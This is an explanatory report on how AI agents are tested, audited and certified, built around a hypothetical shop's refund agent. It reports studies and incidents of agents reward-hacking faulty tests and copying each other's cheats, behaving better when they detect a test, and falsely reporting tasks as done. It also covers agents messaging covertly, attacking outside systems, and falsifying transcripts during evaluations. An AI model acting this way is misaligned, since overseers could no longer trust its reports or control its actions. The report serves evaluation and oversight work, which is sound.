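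Lee and colleagues added versions of the tasks in which the otherwise forbidden action was allowed, to detect agents that keep the rules only by doing nothing. One model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tool at all, so part of its good behaviour was failure to do the job. The scenarios don't test whether an agent asks for help at the right time, because nobody was available to answer. The shop could test this by adding a staff member who replies, then counting the questions the agent should have asked but didn't and the ones it asked unnecessarily.

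### Faults in the benchmarks

All these scores depend on the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing those tasks raised the models' measured accuracy considerably and also improved their calibration, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

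Cao and colleagues found further faults by reading individual runs. Some tasks left out legitimate solutions. In others, one check accepted an alternative solution while another rejected it for changing the database. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act, and this produced some accidental successes.

An agent can also find an answer instead of working it out. Luo and Peng (2026) compared runs in which a source contained the right answer with runs in which the same source contained a matching wrong one (*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*). In one set of tests, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer, so much of the success came from copying. The shop could cause this problem if it built tests from old cases and left the employee's final decision in the order notes.

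Testers can prevent some of these faults by running a known correct solution through each task before using the task, as Banerjee and colleagues did. This shows that the task is solvable and that the checks accept at least one good solution, but not that they accept all good solutions or reject all bad ones. To find solutions that were wrongly rejected or accepted, people have to read samples of both the failures and the successes.

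### Errors of AI judges

Many of the figures on policy and honesty come from AI judges. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge all three models, including GPT-5 itself. They checked 150 of its verdicts by hand and confirmed 89.3%. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. Agreement was high, but the checks concentrated on violations the judge had reported and provide little evidence about those it missed. The true share of corrupt successes could therefore be higher, and GPT-5 may have been lenient with its own runs.

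A tester can correct for a judge's errors after labelling a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs by hand. If the judge's detection rate is *d* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then:

true violation rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the refund agent's runs, and the labelled sample shows that it catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of clean runs. The true violation rate is then (12% − 3%) ÷ (60% − 3%), or about 16%. This correction fails if the judge hardly distinguishes good runs from bad ones. It would not have worked for Im's judge, which passed all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample.

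It is usually better to limit what the judge decides. Lee and colleagues identified violations entirely with code, using tool logs and the system's final state, and used a judge only to classify how and why the violations happened. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark, a judge assesses the wording of replies but can't overrule the checks on actions and records.

Checks written in code also make mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a program to flag cheating by coding agents. Language models then reviewed every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest, with the experimental condition hidden. In the first experiment, only 78% of the program's flags were correct. After a revision, at least 99.4% were correct in each of the next six experiments.

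### Agents that detect a test

The Five Eyes cyber agencies warn that an agent may behave better in tests than at work. If it does, its test results will overstate how trustworthy it is, even with a perfect answer key and judge. An agent might recognise a test from invented names, round order numbers or a request that looks like a trap.

The shop can check whether the agent behaves differently when it detects a test by replaying real cases. Suppose the agent asked for a photo before paying in 170 of 200 real damage claims. The shop replaces the customers' names, runs the same claims in a test copy, and finds that the agent asks for a photo in 196. The gap of 13 percentage points is too large to be chance, but a model update or missing data in the copy could also cause it. To isolate the effect of detection, the shop can run two versions of each case in the copy, one with obvious signs of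 a test, such as addresses ending in "example.com", and one without. A difference in results would show that the signs affect the agent's behaviour, but matching results wouldn't rule out an effect of detection, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

The usual way to stop agents recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. Lee and colleagues' seven fictional organisations have 1,301 people in their staff directories, 471 internal documents and 8,066 background chat messages. This detail probably makes the test harder to recognise, although an agent might still recognise it because every approver is away. Realism also changes the difficulty of the task, so a higher violation rate in a more realistic test doesn't prove that agents had recognised the simpler one as a test.

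A tester can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent did not detect the test. For the behaviour that matters most, the organisation deploying the agent should compare test results with records from live use.

### Why single-agent scores don't add up

Organisations increasingly have several agents work together, and one agent's behaviour can change how the others behave. Vaid studied this with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to pass the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating on the test is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a good score.

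Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated.

If 16 such agents work together, their single-agent scores predict about one cheater (16 × 0.07 = 1.1), and there is a 69% chance that at least one agent cheats. If the system accepts the cheater's work and the other 15 agents see it, the 94% rate implies that about 14 of them will cheat too.

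The contrast between 7% and 94% somewhat overstates the teammate's influence, because the instructions for teams also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In a cleaner comparison that changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, one cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. With GPT-4.1, the same change raised the rate from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rate went from 17% to 58%.

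Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The problems also came from a published benchmark, which a model might recognise.

The evidence supports two plausible explanations for the spread. Agents may treat the label as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had later overturned the decision. They may also copy a cheat because the record shows them a method that works. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated. A deployer that measures only how many violations its reviewer blocks would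 miss this effect.

Early warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating. With one cheater in the record and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to an agent that handles refunds.

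Dividing work between agents can also remove information that a rule depends on. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) uses a bank's policy manual and a coordinating agent that sees its subagents' written reports but not what they saw or did. If one of the shop's agents read the e-mails and another paid the refunds, the first could fail to mention that a photo was missing, and the second would have no reason to refuse. The shop should test all the agents together and plant one violation to see how many other agents repeat it.

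### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Controlled experiments test only the problems that researchers have thought of. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) was more open-ended. Its six agents had persistent memory, e-mail accounts, file storage, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them fail.

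The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and accepted a false identity. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Marín and Chaudhary add that one loop lasted nine days and that an agent disclosed 124 e-mail records to someone who wasn't entitled to them. In another case, an agent meant to protect a secret disabled its own e-mail program without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

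The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to help forge an e-mail and rejected attempts at manipulation, and in one case agents coordinated their response to a suspicious request. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur, so the eleven cases don't give a failure rate.

The agents had far more access than most deployers should allow, including unrestricted use of the command line. Least privilege would have prevented some of the damage. In several cases, however, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Restricting access would not have prevented this, because an agent with only one tool can still tell a customer that it has paid a refund when it hasn't.

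## What does a certificate for an AI agent show?

Few shops could run all of these tests on an agent they had bought. A vendor may instead offer them a certificate as evidence that an outside organisation has checked the agent, or the company behind it, against a written list of requirements. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1, a private certification standard specifically for agents. KPMG, which holds a certificate for one of its own systems, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Fin sells a customer-service agent similar to the one the shop uses.

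### What AIUC-1 requires

The standard's July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC reproduces the release in its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | One that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
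| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data the agent can reach, according to its task and role |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

These requirements contain about 180 more specific controls. AIUC lists nearly two-thirds of them as things a company "should" do and the rest as things it "may" do. Other sources count far fewer controls, apparently because they treat each requirement as one. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, for example, gives 49 for the January 2026 version.

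AIUC revises the standard every quarter and keeps a public changelog. In the first quarter of 2026 it merged two requirements, one on documenting system changes and one on transparency reports, into others. A buyer should therefore ask which release the auditor used.

Several safeguards the shop would want are only in the "may" group, including human approval of sensitive tool calls, tamper-evident logs, and records of each tool call's parameters and results. AIUC also describes two whole requirements as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, and letting users pause or redirect the agent. The certificate alone therefore doesn't show that anyone at the shop can stop the refund agent.

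A company can meet the AIUC-1 standard with less detailed records than AIUC recommends to banks. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues that oversight should rely on records of tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions the agent used, and any human approvals. Under AIUC-1, a company should track all tool calls, but recording those details is optional.

### One certification, from scoping to renewal

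Suppose the vendor of the shop's customer-service package applies for a certificate.

1. **Scoping.** The vendor decides which agents to put forward. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. The vendor chooses its refund agent because it moves money.
2. **Closing gaps.** AIUC's staff collect the vendor's policies, technical documents and testing procedures. They identify what is missing and help the vendor to fix it.
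3. **Control audit.** A separate firm with AIUC's accreditation assesses the controls. According to Sensiba, one of these firms, the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls this part the Operational Controls Audit and says it covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls.
4. **Technical testing.** AIUC tests the agent itself, with thousands of adversarial prompts by Sensiba's account. For an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund, AIUC's own example has the tester attempt forbidden actions, access to restricted data, and decisions outside the agent's scope.
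5. **Decision.** The auditor writes a report and Sensiba says it then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the page for a podcast with an AIUC co-founder and a guest from Schellman, mentions a 100-page report.
6. **Retest and renewal.** AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and the company goes through a new assessment each year.

Schellman estimates that the assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives a range of four to ten weeks and says the certificate is valid for 12 months.

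At 10,000 requests a month, the shop's agent handles about 30,000 requests between two quarterly tests. If the vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, all of those requests may go to a version that no outsider has attacked. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in test performance as an example, but the vendor approves those changes itself. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model, new instructions or wider permissions. The shop could require the same in its contract.

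### No published pass mark

The requirements and controls don't include a maximum failure rate. For tool calls, a company has to appoint qualified outside testers, have them test at least every three months, and document the results and its response. An agent could in principle meet these conditions after failing many tests, if the company recorded the failures and followed up. AIUC reviews the audit and test results before it issues a certificate, and may well refuse an agent that fails badly, but the standard doesn't specify which results would lead to a refusal.

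As with government guidance, a single limit would not suit every agent. In AIUC's refund example, the assessment report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retest, and the bank then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A buyer who sees only a badge on the vendor's website, without the report, can't make that decision.

Suppose testers attack two vendors' agents 5,000 times each. One agent never fails, though attacks of the same kind could still succeed up to about 0.06% of the time. The other fails 100 times, or 2%, and its vendor fixes the worst problems. The published requirements don't prevent both agents from holding the same certificate, so the shop should ask both vendors for their full test results from before and after any repairs.

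Some certificate holders claim more than this evidence supports. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced that its certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also distinguished certification, which indicates that something meets specified criteria, from assessing whether a particular deployment's controls work.

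### Who checks the auditors?

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises several structural objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One concerns accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial. National accreditation bodies oversee the firms that issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But AIUC accredits the AIUC-1 auditors itself, so the standard's authority depends on AIUC's own.

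AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board recommends openness about assessors' competence, independence and conflicts of interest. This would help buyers see a problem, but it would not give anyone outside AIUC the power to remove a poor auditor.

The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report on a company's security controls. In October 2026 it launched an assurance offering with AIUC that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's backing makes AIUC-1 more credible, but it answers Zeltser's objection only if someone other than AIUC decides who may audit against AIUC-1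 and inspects their work.

Another problem is that vendors choose their own auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Vendors now have more firms to choose from. Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as AIUC-1 auditors, and Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on November 4. More competition may lower prices, but it also makes it easier for a vendor to find a lenient auditor.

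AIUC controls the technical tests, so a vendor can't shop around for a lenient tester. But AIUC isn't neutral, because its staff help the vendor close gaps and later test the result, which means they partly judge their own advice. AIUC also has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, as it disclosed to the Financial Stability Board. And if its tests miss a type of attack, they miss it for every certified agent. AIUC acknowledges this danger in general terms, warning that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

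These problems aren't unique to AIUC. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the challenges for a trusted market in AI assurance and what the government could do to support its quality.

### What exactly did the auditor examine?

Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to certify. A vendor could certify a version that only answers questions about deliveries, then sell the shop one that also pays refunds under the same product name.

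AIUC gave a better answer in its response, where it proposed a definition of an agent and suggested that an assurance record identify the configuration assessed, the agent's operating limits, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, and the changes that would require a new assessment. If every AIUC-1 certificate came with such a record, most of Zeltser's objection would no longer apply. But AIUC made these suggestions for banks and their supervisors, and the July requirements don't include the definition or require anyone to publish the record.

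AIUC also concedes that a certificate for a vendor's product can't show that a customer has configured it properly. In this example, the vendor may have had its agent certified with a refund limit of $50 and access to one order at a time. If the shop raises the limit to $200 and lets the agent read the whole customer list, the certificate no longer covers the set-up in use.

The evidence for some requirements may not involve the agent at all. Zeltser advises buyers to check the testing behind the safety and society areas, because documents alone can satisfy some of those controls. For both requirements in the society area, which cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the vendor is asked for test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is sensible for a small vendor that couldn't run such tests, but the certificate then adds nothing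 to the model developer's findings.

### Does insurance give AIUC a reason to be strict?

Zeltser considers AIUC's incentives the most important problem, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high.

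AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues more broadly that an insurer who puts a price on data leaks and other failures will discipline companies faster than any framework document, because companies can't deploy an agent that nobody will insure. This has some force, since an insurer has to pay if the agent fails a month later, while an ordinary auditor keeps its fee.

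Its force depends on who bears the losses. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns a commission on policies that a partner insurer carries, plus a bonus that depends on how those policies perform (a contingent commission). Mindgard sells AI security services, so it has an interest in this market. If Mindgard's description is right, AIUC risks much less than an insurer would.

Suppose, with invented figures, that customers pay $10 million in premiums, and AIUC receives 15% as commission and another 5% if claims stay low. If certified agents then cause $20 million of insured losses, the partner insurer pays for them, while AIUC loses its $500,000 bonus but keeps its $1.5 million commission. AIUC might also lose its partner and its reputation, so it still has a reason to avoid bad certificates, but the insurer has a much stronger one. The shop would therefore learn more from what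 the insurer demands before it covers an agent than from the fact that AIUC sells insurance.

Insurance also creates an incentive to prevent only the harms that a policy covers. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to a stranger and nobody makes a claim, the insurer loses nothing. Neely therefore suggests asking vendors who insures their agent and what the policy excludes.

Premiums could eventually provide evidence that certified agents fail less often, if insurers with years of claims data charged much less to insure them. That evidence seems a long way off. The podcast with AIUC's co-founder has a segment on Lloyd's of London and "synthetic loss data", meaning simulated losses, which an insurer would hardly need if it had enough real claims. A discount based on simulations would reflect the insurer's expectations rather than actual losses.

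### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the AI Controls Matrix

The shop's vendor may hold other certificates or reports, and they cover different things.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, and Tamura's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the standard as a structured framework for governing AI responsibly. Unlike AIUC-1, it has independent accreditation. For instance, national bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman was the first firm the US body accredited for it.

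The certificate applies to the organisation, but the audit can include individual systems. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 recertification* describes a renewal audit of three to seven days, in which auditors follow about 10 to 20 AI systems from end to end. Their checks include whether human oversight works in production. If a vendor has 100 systems and the auditors pick 15 at random, there is an 85% chance they miss the refund agent. They may instead select it deliberately because it handles money, so the shop should ask whether it was included. The renewed certificate lasts three years, which is a long time for an agent whose model may change several times a year. Sprinto sells compliance software, and the details may vary between auditors.

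In a **SOC 2** report, licensed independent accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type 2 report covers how effectively the controls operated over a period, so it could show that the vendor promptly removed former employees' access throughout the year. Access controls matter for the refund agent because someone with a stolen administrator's login could raise its limits without any prompt injection. But Zeltser notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the criteria until January 15, 2027 (*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

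**The AI Controls Matrix** of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is a catalogue of controls in 18 domains. The Alliance published its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) on June 22. The matrix comes with instructions for auditors but is not itself a certificate. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell an auditor to verify that a company has audit policies for each cloud environment it uses, tailored to the AI it runs there. They also tell auditors to use professional judgement because the technology changes quickly, so two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same company.

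The matrix is useful to the shop because it has separate guidelines for different roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* cover organisations that use AI services from others and are responsible for their own internal controls. The vendor's certificates don't cover those controls. Nobody at the vendor can check whether the shop's staff look at the customer's photo before they approve a $300 refund.

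### What the shop could claim

The table shows what each document would let the shop tell a customer or regulator about the refund agent. It assumes the vendor holds the first three documents and the shop has had its own audit against the matrix.

| Document | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 certificate | "At its last annual audit, the vendor's agent met the AIUC-1 requirements that applied to it" | "The agent is safe", or "it keeps to our refund policy" |
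| AIUC-1 certificate with the latest retest report | "AIUC attacked this version within the past three months, with these results" | "Nobody can trick the agent" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | "The vendor has an audited system for managing its AI risks" | "Auditors tested the refund agent" |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | "The vendor's general security controls worked over the period covered, apart from the exceptions listed" | "The agent resists instructions hidden in e-mails" |
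| Audit against the AI Controls Matrix | "An auditor checked our own controls over the AI we buy" | "The agent makes few mistakes" |

The second row depends on the shop asking for the report. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest. He also recommends checking whether an AIUC-1 holder has ISO/IEC 42001, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it.

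None of these documents would support the claim that the agent never pays more than $200 on an order without approval. AIUC-1 comes closest, because it has a control for transaction caps. But an auditor could reasonably accept the shop's cap on single refunds, which didn't stop the agent from overpaying through several smaller ones. The shop therefore has to test for split payments itself, or ask AIUC's testers to do so under the requirement on customer-defined risks.

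### Do certified agents fail less often?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that certifying AI agents reduces failures. Announcements of new certificates, such as the one for the accounting software company BlackLine that Bramwell (2026) covers in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, show only that more vendors want the certificate.

Certification could reduce failures, because it makes vendors look for gaps and fix them, and testers then attack the agent every three months. But it could have little effect if the tests cover only well-known attacks, or if most failures come from how customers configure the agent.

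Comparing certified and uncertified agents could mislead, because careful vendors are probably more likely to apply for certification, and their agents might have had fewer failures anyway. Certified agents may also do riskier work, since a vendor has more reason to pay for a certificate if its agent handles money. This would make certification look less effective than it is. The comparison would also need many agents. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident in a year, researchers would need about 430 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

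AIUC could produce useful evidence sooner from its own tests. It assesses agents before vendors close the gaps and tests them again every quarter, so it could publish how failure rates change. If the average attack success rate fell from 8% to 2%, with new attacks of similar strength each time, the process would probably have made the agents harder to attack.

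## What do disclosures, surveys and incidents show about agents in use?

Nobody has measured how often certified agents fail, so buyers have to rely on evidence about agents in general. Developers disclose some of their safety tests, researchers survey the people who build and run agents, and investigators publish accounts of incidents. All three groups choose what to publish, so a test or incident may have happened even if none of them reported it.

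### The 2025 AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, had made public by December 31, 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the chat and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and it had to be a general-purpose product that anyone could use without programming. An agent that only handles refunds would not count as general-purpose, so the index covers products such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, but none quite like the shop's.

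Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers did not test how the agents behave. Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these eight fields (56%).

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
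|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The count of four system cards is slightly uncertain, because one of the paper's case studies mentions only two.

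A low number in the table doesn't prove that developers skipped the tests. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they found no evidence of something, and "none" only when they could confirm that it doesn't exist. Five developers published internal safety results, but others may have run tests without publishing them, so the share of agents with such tests could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and four sent substantive comments.

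Some disclosures also contain too little detail to be useful. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, had an outside firm try to break into its system but published neither the method nor the results. A shop could list this as "third-party testing" on a checklist without knowing how the agent responds to an e-mail containing injected instructions.

Safety information was missing most often for enterprise agents. The researchers found none for 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products. Companies that sell enterprise platforms mostly present safety as compliance and data security, and often leave customers to set up guardrails. The platform's developer doesn't know which tools and instructions a customer will add, so the customer has to test the finished agent.

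Some of the index's findings are probably out of date. For example, 21 agents had no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI, but the EU's disclosure rule took effect seven months after the index's cut-off date.

### Measuring Agents in Production

Public documents can't show how companies check their agents internally. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents, interviewing 20 teams and collecting 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. The survey results below come from the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

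The best-known finding is that 74% of deployed agents use human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct. By comparison, 52% use an AI judge and 42% use fixed rules. These figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several methods. The finding is worded as 74% that "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the answers show only that they use it.

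Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, 23 of whom reported human evaluation. Even if the 31 were a random sample of all deployed agents, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. Among all 86 systems, the share using human evaluation could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other 55 used it, to 91%, if all of them did.

Sixty people answered a question about autonomy in the survey by Pan and colleagues. Of their agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Staufer and colleagues describe several enterprise platforms whose agents run without any human involvement once an event triggers them, but they recorded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, while Pan and colleagues asked what teams had actually built. A shop could buy a platform that allows full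 autonomy and still require a person to approve every refund.

In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between two versions in live use. Some teams had no quick way to learn whether the agent was right. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes may become visible only when a patient's treatment is delayed or money is lost.

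The teams limited the harm from errors by restricting what agents could do. Some agents could read data but not change it, and 52% of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can spot mistakes before a customer is affected. Interviewed teams also said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. This may be reasonable for a read-only agent inside a company, but less so for the shop's agent, which pays out money and reads e-mail from strangers.

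Pan and colleagues recruited respondents at agent conferences, through a university course and through professional networks, so the sample probably over-represents skilled and enthusiastic teams. Companies including Accenture, Amazon, Google and IBM supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work for IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The study is more useful for explaining why teams limit their agents. A human who evaluates an agent may still miss most of its errors, as the experiments with planted commands showed.

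### Why surveys of governance readiness disagree

Consultancies and software companies regularly publish surveys on whether organisations are "ready" to govern agents. The headline figures can differ widely, and much of the difference often comes from how the questions are worded. Suppose 100 companies answer a survey. Seventy have an AI policy, 40 have one that mentions agents, and 15 have tested the controls on at least one agent. From the same answers, one sponsor could accurately report that 70% of companies have AI governance in place, and another that 85% have never tested their agents' controls.

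Questions about adoption have the same problem. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, in which 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" could include one employee using a free trial. Of the 306 people who answered Pan and colleagues' survey, nearly all presumably interested in agents, only 28% clearly described a system in production or a pilot.

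Sampling can also distort survey results substantially. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies (20%) have good controls. If 30% of those companies answer a survey but only 10% of the rest do, 60 of the 140 responses (43%) will come from companies with good controls. Inviting ten times as many companies would produce the same error at the same response rates.

Surveys also differ in whom they ask and what they count. An executive may know that a policy exists but not whether the software enforces it, which an engineer would know. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, but some of their employers may have kept logs without telling them. A company with one well-controlled agent and 50 it doesn't know about might count as "ready" in a survey of companies, even though 98% of its agents have no controls.

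Survey sponsors have an interest in particular answers. A firm that sells governance software benefits if companies appear unprepared, and one that sells agents benefits if everyone else seems to be adopting them. Staufer and colleagues warn that estimates such as McKinsey's are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. A sponsor can influence the findings without falsifying anything by choosing the wording, the mailing list and which result to put in the headline. Readers can judge a survey better if they have the full questionnaire and the number of people who answered each question. Even a careful survey relies on asking people, which auditors call inquiry and rank as the weakest evidence that a control works.

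### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on what companies believe about their own controls. The most complex one so far happened during an evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a practice target through a given software flaw. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from outside systems.

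METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked.

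A simple count of messages between isolated agents could have warned OpenAI. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so the threshold is zero. Within hours of the first message on the evening of July 8, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand. The attack started on July 11, which left more than two days to respond. Tracking the share of tasks with a known working solution could have provided an earlier warning, since impossible tasks set off much of the cheating.

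Isolation between agents was the control that failed. The shared service let agents see each other's activity, and nobody had designed it to keep users apart. A reviewer who inspected each agent's environment separately could have found every setting correct and still missed the connection through the shared service.

METR's report has much less detail on how people detected the attack, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope. It does show that agents can falsify logs. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had falsified some parts, though only on a small scale. Deployers therefore need a record that the agent can't reach, such as the payment service's own ledger.

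METR is open about the investigation's limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that incident reports, too, are partly negotiated.

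A fuller investigation would take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

### Anthropic's search through its own evaluations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were instructed to find a secret on a fictional company's computer and told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed,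 then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database.

A tester could have caught the fault before each run by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment, which should fail every time. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, which would have been a second control.

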